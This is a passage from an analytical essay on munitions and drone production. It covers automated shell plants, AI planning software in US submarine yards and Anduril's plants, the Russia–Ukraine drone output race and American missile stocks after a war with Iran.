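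The plant still needs workers. At the ground-breaking, Rheinmetall (2024) expected to create 500 jobs, and a company recruitment page introduces the foreman of the forging and heat treatment department. The 2024 plan also called for the site to make 1,900 tonnes of explosive a year, along with rocket engines and warheads, as part of a complete German supply chain. Making the explosive on site should help more in a crisis than cutting another hundred jobs in the forging hall.

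GAU's *Rheinmetall's planned 155 mm factory in Ukraine faces shutdown* (2026) reports that the company's Ukrainian project may close after more than two and a half years without producing any shells.

American builders took nine months on average to put up a shell-loading plant in the early 1940s. Unterlüß took 15 months to reach test production, Camden took two years to open, and Mesquite will have taken more than four years from the first order to its first usable shell, if it produces one in 2027. These schedules don't support the fear that automation will leave rivals only weeks to respond to a new factory. A rival watching these sites would have had more time to react than Germany or Japan had in 1940.

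### Why some missiles surged and others did not

Loidolt (2025), of the Pentagon's National Defense University, concludes in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* that funding after the invasion does not explain which weapons the United States managed to make faster. He compared four Army-managed guided munitions that the United States gave to Ukraine. Officials or manufacturers had said they wanted to speed up production of each. For each munition, he compared the Army's purchases from 2002 to 2024 with two measures of capacity: what the line could make in one eight-hour shift five days a week, and the most it could make with existing facilities.

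| Munition | Buying before the invasion | Production, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile | No US purchase for 18 years | Missiles ordered in May 2022 not due before mid-2026 |
| Javelin, an anti-tank missile | Line barely active | Up 14 percent |
| GMLRS, a guided artillery rocket | More than 26,000 from 2017 to 2021, including foreign orders | Up 40 percent |
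| PAC-3 MSE, a Patriot interceptor | More than 1,000 from 2015 to 2021 | Up more than 100 percent |

Emergency funding reached all of these programs quickly. The Army issued a Stinger order within 20 days of receiving the money. But engineers had to redesign some parts of the missile's seeker that were no longer on sale, and most of the workers who knew how to assemble it by hand had retired. Javelin's makers aimed to double output, but the line's maximum rate fell after the invasion, partly because its rocket motor supplier had supply problems.

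Steady orders had given the other two programs time to find such problems early. For the GMLRS rocket, managers had bought a lifetime supply of a critical chip, and by 2021 the manufacturer was already building up a second motor supplier. The Patriot interceptor's maker began expanding its factory in 2019 and finished in late 2022. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the company had planned to reach 500 missiles a year, and it reached 550 a year sooner than projected.

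Four cases are too few to prove a rule, and Loidolt acknowledges that they are neither a random sample nor perfectly comparable. The Army may also have bought more of the missiles it valued most and then pushed hardest to make more of them in the crisis, in which case the early orders would be partly a symptom of that preference. The dates are evidence against this being the full explanation, because the Patriot factory's expansion, the chip purchases and the work with a second motor supplier all began before the invasion. The study also stops in 2024, too soon for much of the crisis money to have produced results.

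Shell production fits the pattern fairly well. All the growth in steel shell bodies came from plants that were already running in 2022, and the new plant made none. But a running line doesn't guarantee enough output, as Scranton's shortfall shows.

The Pentagon had already concluded after a 1982 exercise, Proud Saber 83, that six months of industrial surge would yield only a negligible increase in production. A later study of 35 key munitions, which Loidolt cites, found that 98 percent of the critical parts made by lower-level suppliers had only one source. Even with robotic assembly, the slowest supplier in such a chain still limits output.

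### What robots speed up

The clearest gain is in labor at the final stages. To add a night shift, a conventional plant must find, train and house more workers. A plant like Glascoed can in principle run overnight with the same small crew of technicians, plus relief staff. A single eight-hour shift, five days a week, uses 40 of the week's 168 hours, so a plant that needed no extra workers could make at most about four times as much by running nonstop, before allowing for maintenance. The Army has asked for something similar in its $635 million filling complex in Iowa, which is meant to run economically at either its peak rate or the lowest rate that keeps it going (Chambers 2025, *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility*).

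Once an automated plant is built, spare capacity would shorten the time needed to raise output, and it would be hard to see from outside. Satellites can count buildings, but a plant limited to one shift looks much like one that could run four times as long. The spare capacity would be of little use unless steel bodies and explosive arrived at the same pace.

Explosives are made by a separate industry, and robots on a filling line do not increase its output. Before the Camden plant opened, Major General John Reim, who ran the Army's ammunition office, told Janes that steel had limited production at the start of the war but that explosive fills and propellants had since become the limit. He was probably counting on Mesquite, because by 2026 the inspector general again listed steel as the main constraint. New chemistry may do more than robotics to increase the supply of explosives. BAE has been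 developing a way to make explosives in a continuous flow without nitrocellulose or nitroglycerine, and expected industrial-scale capacity by the end of 2026. The US Army has given a $435 million no-bid contract for a TNT factory to a company that Repkon's chief executive co-founded. The company, now called Paligen Technologies, says it is wholly separate from Repkon.

Automation can make tooling a worse bottleneck. Presses like Scranton's are old, but General Dynamics knows how to run them and is going back to them. Fewer companies make specialized robotic lines, and the line at Mesquite came from a single company, which kept the passwords. A flexible line that switched between calibers as easily as Repkon promised would help greatly in a surge, but nobody has yet shown one doing so at scale.

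Each new plant, however automated, must make sample shells and pass qualification tests, because an army has to know that a shell will not burst in the barrel. Robots may help in the long run by making every shell alike, and sensors along the line may catch faults early, but a new process at first needs more testing. The live trials at Glascoed are part of this stage, and AI will shorten it only if inspectors come to trust simulated or automated checks in place of some physical ones.

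Automation doesn't create orders. Companies won't keep spare production lines open without them, and governments buy in bursts. Washington is now focused on missiles, which the war with Iran has used up quickly, and a former Army official told ProPublica that ordinary ammunition was "back on the back burner". An automated plant with no orders stops producing much as Stinger's line did, although it would lose fewer skilled workers. AI scheduling software, which American shipyards and drone factories are adopting faster than shell plants, doesn't create orders either.

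In a later article, *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production*, Loidolt (2026) suggests treating warm production lines as part of military readiness. He also wants officials to decide in advance, through careful but quiet planning, which hostile statements or acts should set off a surge. That would save months, but it would also create a trigger for arms production that resembles a mobilization order. A rival that noticed the extra shifts might not know whether they were a precaution or preparation for war. The plants' current pace limits this danger, because a government that learned of a surge at Scranton would have months to ask what it was for, whereas Berlin in July 1914 thought it had a day or two to respond to Russia's mobilization.

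## AI in American shipyards and drone factories

The robots at Mesquite failed at shaping and moving steel, whereas the US Navy is using AI to plan where parts and workers should be each day. This planning matters more for a nuclear submarine than for a shell because only two American shipyards build the submarines, thousands of firms supply them, and one missing valve can leave a crew of pipefitters idle.

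### What ShipOS does

In December 2025 the Navy announced ShipOS (Shipbuilding Operating System), a $448 million program. The Navy hired Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose Maven system helps US forces choose targets and plan operations. *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025) quotes a Navy spokesperson as saying that ShipOS would combine data from the software that yards and suppliers already use, and that they would keep that software.

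The software draws its data from firms' order and stock systems, and from older databases, emails and spreadsheets. According to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Deploys Artificial Intelligence System*, an account of the Navy's May 2026 shipbuilding plan, it uses this data to track material prices, suppliers' performance, parts in stock, the use of labor and machines, and likely delays. In DefenseScoop's *How the new Navy-Palantir ‘ShipOS’ partnership is informed by Project Maven* (2025), Palantir's head of shipbuilding, Matthew Babin, says a program manager would see the hulls under construction, how each stands against its schedule, which supplies are on the way, and "the lever that I have to pull to make this piece go faster". AI runs production here only in the sense that it does much of the planning, and a person still has to act on it.

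The first users of Palantir's ShipOS software are the two private submarine builders, General Dynamics Electric Boat and Huntington Ingalls, three public shipyards that repair submarines, and more than 100 suppliers, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI* (2025). The contract lasts two years. Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production* (2025) reports that Palantir's pay depends heavily on results, such as cutting the delivery time for a particular valve from 12 months to 10. When the contract ends, the Navy wants the firms to find the software useful enough to pay for it themselves.

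### Planning hours and finished submarines

The result the Navy quotes most comes from a trial at Electric Boat, where the software cut submarine schedule planning from 160 hours to under ten minutes, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025). At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, material reviews went from taking weeks to taking under an hour. The Navy's shipbuilding plan, published five months later, gave the same figures for both sites.

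The hours saved are a tiny share of the hours spent building submarines. Gossrow (2026) reports in *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* that construction hours reached nearly 29 million in 2026. Redoing that 160-hour schedule by hand every week of the year would have taken 8,320 hours, or about 0.03 percent of the total. Any real benefit therefore has to come from better plans. A planner who can redo the schedule in ten minutes can move welders to another section on the day a part turns out to be late, instead of working from a wrong plan for a month. That helps if the yard has another section ready for them, but even a perfect schedule changes little if every section is waiting for parts or the yard has too few welders.

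In April 2026 Shelby Oakley of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, testified that as of June 2025 shipyards were building one Virginia-class attack submarine a year, half the Navy's goal. The Navy accepted two in 2025, both more than three years late. Oakley (2026), in *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, attributes the delays partly to crowded or aging yards and to low wages that make it hard to keep welders, pipefitters and machinists. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists labor problems and unfinished designs among the common reasons ships cost more.

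Submarine delivery figures improved in 2026. The Navy commissioned two Virginia-class boats early in the year, and in November it expected two more within two months. Days of maintenance delay across the submarine fleet fell from 1,400 in fiscal 2024 to 800 in 2025 and 500 in 2026. The first Columbia-class boat, which will carry nuclear missiles, was in serious trouble in the spring, when the weekly pace of work implied about four more years of construction. The yard has since raised that pace to nearly 2.5 times its spring level, according to Gossrow's *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (2026). At the new pace, four years of work would take about 19 months.

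ShipOS probably explains little of this. Maintenance delays fell by 43 percent in fiscal 2025, which ended before the Navy launched ShipOS, and by a slightly smaller share the year after. Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the submarine programs, credited stocks of spare parts built up over three years. He has also cut the time it takes to certify a supplier. For the Columbia boat, Gossrow lists 24-hour shifts, higher wages, better yard facilities and closer coordination with suppliers. ShipOS may have helped with the coordination, but the other measures don't depend on AI.

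The Pentagon has spent more than $10 billion on the submarine industry since fiscal 2018, but it is also poorly equipped to measure the software's contribution. Oakley examined the files on 15 of the most expensive projects and found that only a few recorded a starting point, an expected result and progress toward it. Without those records, nobody can separate the effect of software from that of a pay rise.

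### Anduril's "software-defined" plants

Anduril, a Californian maker of drones and military software, is building new plants around its own software instead of adding software to old ones, an approach it calls software-defined production. A program called ArsenalOS handles work instructions, task order, the movement of materials, inspection steps and paperwork, and shows managers progress in real time (Harper 2026, *White House, Anduril announce plans for new ‘software-defined’ shipyard*).

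Such a line could switch products partly by changing files. At a bench where a worker bolts fuel tanks into a drone, the software can put new instructions on the screen, call up a different kit of parts, replace the inspection checklist and reschedule the benches further down the line. The worker can adapt quickly if the job is small. Anduril's president, Chris Brose, told reporters that the company breaks complex tasks done by very skilled people into simpler ones for a larger workforce.

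Software cannot replace the frames that hold an airframe in place, the molds for its body, the supplier of its engine or the flight tests that a buyer requires. A line could therefore switch between two similar drones far more easily than from drones to submarine parts. The key figure to request from Anduril is its changeover time, measured from the last good unit of one product to the first good unit of the next. A short changeover time would also make the plant harder for a rival to assess than a plant known to make shells, because a cautious rival would have to assume that the whole floor could be used to make whichever weapon it feared most.

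Arsenal-1, in Pickaway County, Ohio, is the first of these plants. Anduril announced it in January 2025, with plans for tens of thousands of weapons a year and about 4,000 jobs by 2035. The state's development corporation put in $310 million. The first Fury, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, came off the line in July 2026 (Shillcock, 2026, *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line*). In October the staff passed 300 (J News Network, 2026, *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees*). The plant took eighteen months to go from announcement to first aircraft, which is quick compared with the new shell plants, but one aircraft doesn't show how many it can make in a month.

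Arsenal-2, which Anduril and the White House announced in October 2026, will make parts of Virginia-class submarines near Baltimore and send them to the two existing yards for final assembly. Anduril is investing $3.7 billion, and the Navy's contract is worth up to $2.9 billion. Williams (2026), in *Anduril wades into traditional shipbuilding arena with major submarine play*, reports that President Trump said the government would hold about 40 percent of the yard. Anduril expects the yard to begin operating in 2030 and is starting earlier in California with simpler items such as torpedo tubes.

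The White House expects Arsenal-2 to create more than 13,000 direct and indirect jobs, and Anduril does not claim that the plant will free arms production from the need for workers. Anduril's plan resembles that of the wartime aircraft firms that hired unskilled workers. This loosens the labor constraint because managers can replace workers more easily and scarce welders lose some bargaining power, but production still requires thousands of people.

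### The value of earlier warning

The fullest case for connecting factories in this way is *Building the WAR MACHINE*, by Little, Sankar and colleagues. It comes from an interested party, as Shyam Sankar is Palantir's chief technology officer. The article argues that the Pentagon can strike targets quickly but cannot easily say how many munitions it has ready or could make, because the prime contractors, their suppliers and the government each have only part of the information, and suppliers are slow to report bad news. It contrasts this with Apple, which sends engineers into its suppliers' plants. Companies would gain too, because they now plan output on poor guesses about what the government will buy.

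The Stinger missile gives the argument some support. A shared record of suppliers might have shown years earlier that its seeker needed new parts, though someone would still have had to pay for the redesign.

The investor site Parameter repeats a claim that the ShipOS software can predict shortages 60 to 180 days ahead, whereas yards used to learn of them on the day they occurred. Even if the claim is right, six months' warning is too little to order a valve that takes a year to arrive, though it's enough to borrow one from another boat or rearrange the work. Repairs may gain more than new construction, since a submarine that leaves the repair yard two months early is available to the fleet immediately.

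Safety is another argument for automation, and a strong one for shell-filling plants like Glascoed. Planning software affects safety less directly. Checks built into every step might catch a bad weld before a submarine dives, but the trials the Navy reported measured planning and review times, not injuries or defects.

### Many plants and one supplier

Palantir's software is spreading well beyond the submarine yards. In August 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg told officials to spend up to $243.9 million on the company's services by the following March. He wrote that the company was helping the Pentagon and its contractors understand delays in making and maintaining critical munitions (Vincent 2026, *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo*). In September the Army gave Palantir $48.1 million to modernize ammunition management (Terrill 2026,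 *Army awards Palantir $48.1M to modernize ammo management*). Mercury Systems, which makes processors for weapons, has also chosen Palantir for factory automation (Edwards 2026, *Mercury, Palantir to Drive Factory Automation for DOW*).

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition* that Feinberg's memo called for no competition and cited none of the legal grounds for skipping it. A Pentagon official told Vincent that such memos are routine and not exclusive to one vendor, but declined to name another company that had received one.

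A dispute with a different supplier shows how hard it can be to stop using a company's software. In February 2026 the Trump administration blacklisted the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir* (Prior, 2026) reports that a federal judge permanently blocked the designation in August. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) notes that in October the military was reportedly still struggling to remove Anthropic's models from critical systems. The dispute concerned military operations, but a factory with years of schedules and stock records in one company's software could have the same trouble switching.

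The yards keep their own systems and could fall back on them if ShipOS failed. This safeguard will weaken as the planners who know how to do the 160-hour job by hand retire or leave.

### Outages and tampering

Failures of this kind have already spread through civilian industry. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers around the world. In September 2025 a cyberattack stopped Jaguar Land Rover's British car plants for more than a month, leaving suppliers without a buyer even when their own computers still worked.

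An outage of ArsenalOS could be worse than an outage of ShipOS, because Anduril's workers take their instructions and inspection steps from ArsenalOS, while shipyard welders can follow the previous day's plan for a while. Tampering is a greater worry than an outage for both systems. If an intruder changed a stock figure to hide a missing valve, the yard might discover the error only when it needed the part, a year after it should have ordered a replacement. Theft could also do damage, because an enemy could see from the combined data which small supplier's plant to sabotage or bomb. Unauthorized access is a practical problem even without AI, as Mesquite's workers learned when someone in Turkey started up their machines.

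Army Recognition reports that the Navy plans to raise the share of shipbuilding work done away from the main yards from about 10 percent to 50 percent. That would leave fewer workers and machines exposed to a single strike, but it would also make the yards depend more on the software that coordinates the sites. If that software failed during a confrontation with China, officials might not know for days whether the cause was a bad update or the first attack of a war.

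### How rivals read the announcements

Governments and companies announce capacity long before they have it.

| Program | Announced goal | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine construction, with ShipOS | One Columbia and two Virginias a year by fiscal 2031 | Two Virginias commissioned early in the year, two more due by January |
| Arsenal-1, Ohio | Tens of thousands of weapons a year, about 4,000 jobs | First Fury built, just over 300 staff |
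| Arsenal-2, Maryland | Large submarine sections, 13,000 direct and indirect jobs | Permits and site preparation, first operations due in 2030 |

A rival that based its plans on the middle column would badly overestimate American output. The Navy's planners have made a similar mistake. Oakley notes that their fiscal 2025 shipbuilding plan assumed industry would clear its backlog and deliver future ships on time and within budget, although it has not done so in the past.

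Rivals can check some of these claims. In July 2026 a Russian state news agency published its own count of late Virginia-class submarines and found that they were more than two years behind schedule on average (RIA Novosti's *ВМС США получат подлодки Virginia с задержкой более чем на два года*, 2026). The agency has an obvious interest in belittling the US Navy, and its articles don't show what Russian intelligence believes. But the count shows that outsiders can easily compare promised submarine deliveries with actual ones, because the Navy launches submarines in public.

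Drones and missiles are harder to count than ships. In July 2026 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anduril to expand production of the Barracuda-500, a long-range missile (Singsit 2026, *Anduril ramp up Barracuda-500 production for US DoW*). Outsiders know about the agreement but can't see how many missiles are in the stockpile. A rival that needs years to build its own plants can't wait for an accurate count, so it may respond to the announced number. The publicity alone could then speed up an arms race years before the factory could affect a war.

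Defenders of these programs want rivals to see the programs and be deterred, but each missed target makes the next one easier to dismiss. If Arsenal-1 does produce thousands of weapons a year, a rival that has learned to discount American announcements might not believe it in time to be deterred. Publishing deliveries alongside targets would help, though it would also reveal the Pentagon's shortfalls.

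## The drone production race between Russia and Ukraine

The drone production race between Russia and Ukraine is easier to follow than most because Ukraine can count Russian drones as they arrive, while outsiders can only guess how many missiles an American plant has finished. It may also be the fastest such race now under way.

The race involves two main kinds of drone. Russia's Shahed-type drones are flying bombs, about 11 feet long, that can cross hundreds of miles of Ukraine. Iran designed them, and Russia calls its own versions Geran. The small drones at the front are mostly first-person-view drones (FPVs), which a pilot steers into the target using live video from the drone's camera.

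### How fast output has grown

Russia began by buying Shahed drones from Iran. The first arrived in August 2022, and within months Russia had made a $1.75 billion deal to build them at Alabuga, an industrial zone in Tatarstan, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. The contract called for 6,000 drones by September 2025. Iran Watch's *Alabuga Drone Plant* cites an estimate that the plant had supplied about 4,500 by April 2024, well ahead of schedule.

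Vadym Skibitsky, the deputy head of Ukraine's military intelligence, says that Russia ordered about 12,000 Shahed-type drones in 2024 and more than 100,000 for 2026 (Odessa Journal, *Vadym Skibitsky*, 2026). His agency puts the 2026 goal at 60,000 long-range drones and 50,000 decoys, which are cheaper drones that draw defensive fire (Cha and Kim, *Human Rights Abuses in Drone Production at Yelabuga*, 2026). The best guide to 2025 production is the number of launches. Anokhin counts 54,538 and estimates that about 32,200 of them were strike drones (*December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, 2026).

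| Year | Russian Shahed-type drones | Ukrainian small drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Imports from Iran only | No reliable national count |
| 2023 | Assembly begins, 300 reported by July | No reliable national count |
| 2024 | About 12,000 ordered | Target of about 1 million |
| 2025 | 54,538 launched, decoys included | Nearly 5 million drones of all types |
| 2026 | More than 100,000 ordered, decoys included | 7 to 9 million FPVs |

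An increase from 12,000 to 100,000 drones in two years means a doubling time of about eight months. If the 2024 order included no decoys, it should be compared with the 60,000 strike drones alone, which gives a doubling time of ten months. These figures are for orders, and the agency reporting them has an interest in making the threat look large while Ukraine is asking for air-defense missiles. Production at a second Russian plant, at Izhevsk, provides a partial check. Defence Blog's *Russia ramps up kamikaze drone production with Chinese help* cites documents obtained by Reuters that show the plant going from 2,000 drones in 2024 to a projected 6,000 or more in 2025, which again implies a doubling time of about eight months.

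Growth has been uneven, though. Monthly launches rose from 2,629 in January 2025 to 6,297 in July, then averaged a little over 5,000 for the rest of the year. Anokhin suspects that the plants had reached their limit or lacked parts. By May 2026 launches had passed 8,000 a month.

The Ukrainian totals come mostly from politicians and soldiers. Ukraine made nearly five million drones in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity, the Institute for Economics and Peace's site. In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million a year and aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Those two figures imply that production doubles about once a year. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, said that Ukraine would make 8 to 9 million FPV drones alone in 2026 (РБК-Україна, *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили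 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*). The Polish site Geekweek's *Wyprzedzili w produkcji USA i kraje NATO. Zbudują 7 mln latających zabójców* put the plan at 7 million.

*Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) bases its headline figure on deliveries to the state procurement agency, which were about 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. That is a rise of 270 percent, not 370, and deliveries to the agency can grow faster than output if the agency takes over purchases that army units and charities used to make.

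Ukrainian intelligence expects Russia to make 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, so its output may be close to Ukraine's. Estimates for 2025 are less certain. The Ukrainian general staff's figures imply that Russia made about four million FPV drones, whereas *Russia builds 3,000 jet-powered Geran-4 drones a month* (Aris, 2026) puts Russia's output of all drones at two million.

Even by the slower estimates, production grew faster than at the shell plants in Texas and Wales. By the faster ones, it grew as quickly as American aircraft production did from 1940 to 1942, though a Shahed is a far simpler machine than a bomber.

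### Workshops in Ukraine, dormitories at Alabuga

An FPV drone consists of a frame, four motors, a few circuit boards, a camera, a control link, a battery and a warhead. Machines cut the frames and place the chips on the boards, often in another company's factory. Workers then solder the wires, bolt the parts together, load the software and test the drone. This work requires little more than benches and trained workers, so hundreds of Ukrainian firms and workshops can do it. A Russian missile that destroys one of them barely reduces total output, and a small shop can change its design as soon as a brigade reports a problem, but many small buyers end up competing for the same parts.

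Russia concentrated production of its long-range drones in two large plants. At Alabuga, officials took over two large halls already under construction for another project. CSIS's *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory*, a study of satellite images, suggests that regular production had begun by September 2023. Two more halls went up between March and September 2024. By early 2026 the complex had as many as 116 buildings and was reportedly making more than 5,500 drones a month.

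Cha and Kim describe two ways the plant recruits workers. Alabuga Polytechnic, a college on the site, recruits Russian students as young as 15 for "work experience". They work shifts of up to 12 hours, their pay depends on strict quotas, and managers threaten them with fines if they tell their families what they are building. A separate program, Alabuga Start, recruits women aged 16 to 22, mainly from Africa, with promises of hospitality jobs and then puts them to work on weapons. The program deducts the cost of their flights, housing and language classes from their pay. A spokesperson for the UN human rights office said this could amount to trafficking if the recruitment is fraudulent and the purpose is exploitation.

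North Korea may be a third source of labor. In November 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia planned to bring in about 12,000 North Koreans at roughly $2.50 an hour. Safronov (2026) reports in *12,000 North Korean Workers Sent to Russia to Help Produce Shahed Drones* that they have been sent. The number is the same as in the plan, so it may not be a count of arrivals.

A Chinese supplier provided Alabuga's line for making drone bodies, according to the Ukrainian site BlackSeaNews' *Китай допоміг Росії вийти на виробництво щомісяця у Алабузі понад 3000 бензинових*, and engineers 3D-print some parts. But final assembly seems to depend heavily on people, because the plant would have little need to recruit teenagers and build them dormitories if robots did the work. The satellite images show 67 finished housing blocks, with room for about 20,000 workers, and more under construction.

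Those dormitories also help outsiders follow the build-up. Kyiv Post's *Russia Expands Alabuga Drone Factory by 340 Hectares* (2026) used them, along with new halls, as evidence of expansion. An automated plant could raise output without adding housing, so analysts would lose one of their better signs of growth. Russia may be hiding some of the work anyway. According to NV's *Russia moves some Shahed production underground at Alabuga* (2026), it is building about 42,000 square meters of underground workshops there to protect production from Ukrainian strikes.

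### Jammers, cables and interceptors

Each side spends much of its effort countering the other's latest improvement. An FPV drone needs a radio link to its pilot and a Shahed needs satellite signals to navigate, so both armies learned early on to jam or fake those signals.

Makers of small drones responded by replacing the radio link with a fiber-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone as it flies. Jammers cannot interfere with a signal inside the cable. Workshops had to install a spool and different electronics and find miles of fiber for every drone. *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, by the Institute for the Study of War in Washington, lists fiber-optic drones among the weapons that Russia used against Ukrainian supply lines.

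The Shahed's designers kept satellite navigation and improved the antenna. An antenna with several elements can cancel signals arriving from a jammer's direction. Four elements can cancel three jammers, and eight can cancel seven. *From Shahed to Geran* follows the changes:

- In mid-2023 the Geran switched from an Iranian antenna with four elements to a Russian one with the same number.
- Between February and May 2024 Ukraine's interception rate rose from 77 to 97 percent. What seems to be a Russian technical report blamed a badly arranged antenna and recommended a circle of eight elements.
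- Gerans carried a circular antenna by January 2025 and a 16-element version by March.

The dates CSIS gives suggest that only the experiments took weeks, although it describes the whole cycle as that quick. The circular antenna came about eight months after the interception rate peaked. In November 2023 a Geran flew with a phone modem and a power bank in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail, possibly the work of Alabuga students. Almost all Gerans carried a standard version by June 2025, but engineers didn't move it inside the body until the end of that year. Hand assembly probably made the experiments easier, because a worker can tape on a new part to test an idea that would require new tooling on a robotic line.

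Ukraine forced a bigger change when it began ramming Shaheds with small interceptor drones that cost about $2,000 each. Russia responded by making its drones faster. Its engineers put a Chinese jet engine into the old airframe, but the resulting Geran-3 could not withstand hard turns. They had to design a new airframe and rebuild the production lines, and Russia cut output in the meantime. The Geran-3 had appeared in large numbers in July 2025. By August 2026, Russia had stopped making it and was building about 3,000 of its successors, the Geran-4 and Geran-5, each month.

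Aris reports that the jet engine in each new drone costs $35,000 to $40,000, about the price that CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* gives for an entire propeller-driven Shahed. Cheap interceptors have therefore pushed Russia into paying perhaps twice as much per drone, even if the jets often get through.

Anokhin's figures suggest that improving the drones mattered more than increasing their number. Between January and December 2025, monthly launches roughly doubled, from 2,629 to 5,131, while hits rose almost tenfold, from 90 to 886. The hit rate grew about fivefold. Better antennas and live video explain some of this increase, as do shorter routes to targets near the border and Ukraine's shortage of air-defense ammunition.

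### The shared dependence on Chinese parts

Russia and Ukraine both build drones with Chinese parts. China makes 90 to 98 percent of the permanent magnets that go into drone motors, according to Vision of Humanity. Russia depends completely on Chinese engines for its jet drones, and a Geran-3 that Ukrainian specialists took apart contained 45 components from China, the United States, Japan and Europe. In 2024 Chinese firms sent Russia more than 685,000 parts for Shahed engines, worth about $0.9 million in total. These parts cost little more than a dollar each on average, which makes them hard for customs officers to stop.

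Western sanctions have mostly led Russia to change suppliers. Izhevsk replaced the Iranian engine with copies from two Chinese makers. A Chinese company shipped antennas labeled as farm equipment.

One sharp drop in launches, from 203 a day in July 2025 to 75 a day in early August, might have been caused by a parts shortage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* lists Ukrainian strikes on component makers and supply problems as possible causes, along with Russia saving drones for a larger attack. Diplomacy is another possibility, since the American and Russian presidents met in Alaska that month. Launches were back above 180 a day in September.

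China has tightened its controls on rare earth exports since 2025. The controls may have raised costs or delayed orders, but Ukrainian drone output still roughly doubled between 2025 and 2026. Nobody has tested a complete cutoff. ISW believes that Russia could not maintain its pace of Shahed drone production without Chinese components (Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*). If so, Beijing could slow this arms race more effectively than either side's air force has.

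### Robots that carry supplies

Drones have made the last few miles to the front so dangerous that both armies now send robots along them. These are low carts on wheels or tracks that an operator steers from a shelter. They bring up ammunition, food and water and carry the wounded back. *Defense Tech Monthly* (2025), published by the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, describes ground robots taking over high-risk engineering work and crews turning supply carts into weapons carriers. A later issue reports that a robot armed with a machine gun took prisoners.

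The robots save lives on particular trips, but there is little sign that they have reduced the number of soldiers either army needs. Like the uncrewed aircraft Harrison describes, each robot still needs people: an operator, someone to repair and load it, and often a drone crew to watch the route.

Infantry is also still essential. According to Firsov, Russian assault groups had 30 to 50 men early in the war and now have two to four, because drones spot and chase almost anyone who moves. But he says Russia can take ground only with infantry, and its losses have grown along with the number of drones. Vision of Humanity puts Russian dead and wounded at about 1.4 million. Both countries still conscript soldiers.

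### Many more drones and no decision

Russian and Ukrainian drone output has grown many times over since 2023, but neither side has won. The simplest explanation is that the two increases largely offset each other. Each side can watch the other's roads and kill whatever moves on them, so advances are slow and costly, and factories replace lost drones quickly enough for the fighting to continue. In 2026, KAS, a German political foundation, expected Russia to continue its war of attrition.

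The Institute for the Study of War judged that Russia's campaign of drone and glide bomb strikes on Ukrainian supply lines probably made possible its advances toward Pokrovsk and later near Hulyaipole. Even after these gains, Russia was still preparing to attack the main belt of fortified cities in Donetsk.

Attrition could also decide the war, and the output figures don't rule this out. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defense minister, set a goal in early 2026 of eliminating 50,000 Russian soldiers a month (Odessa Journal). Russia is trying to exhaust Ukraine's air defenses and power grid, and it had about 6,200 Gerans in stock in August 2026. If either army or either public gives way, historians may conclude that drone production decided the war after several years.

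Drone factories may also have prolonged the war by saving the weaker side. Firsov credits drones with letting Ukraine, the smaller country, control the line of contact, and without them Russia might have won by now. A supporter of Ukraine would consider a longer war better than defeat, so longer wars are not always the worse outcome.

Both sides could expand production at similar speeds during this period. If only one had automated its plants, the gap might have grown too wide for new tactics to close. The case provides no evidence about that scenario, but it does show that cheap designs, Chinese parts and a large supply of motivated or poorly paid workers were enough for a fast arms race without robots on the assembly line.

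The competition has already spread beyond the two countries. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars probably speed up military AI competition between the great powers by testing new weapons and spreading them. The Iranian-designed Shahed drone fits that pattern. China showed a copy at an air show in 2024, and the United States has built its own version, called LUCAS, and used it in its war with Iran.

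## Depleted American stocks and China's factories

Russia and Ukraine replaced their drones about as fast as they used them, but the United States could not do that with its best missiles in 2026. In its 39-day war with Iran, from 28 February until a ceasefire in April, it fired missiles that will take until about 2030 to replace. China, the rival that most worries American planners, has the world's largest manufacturing industry. If unequal productive capacity creates windows of vulnerability, the United States should be in one now.

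### What the Iran war used up

The Pentagon keeps its missile inventories secret, so most public figures are estimates by CSIS. In CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel, and Chris Park add up deliveries since fiscal 2005 from Pentagon budget documents, assuming that a missile lasts 20 years. They subtract 5 percent for training and testing, as well as the missiles that American forces fired in earlier campaigns or gave to Ukraine. They then estimate use against Iran from official statements, Gulf states' data and the forces in the region.

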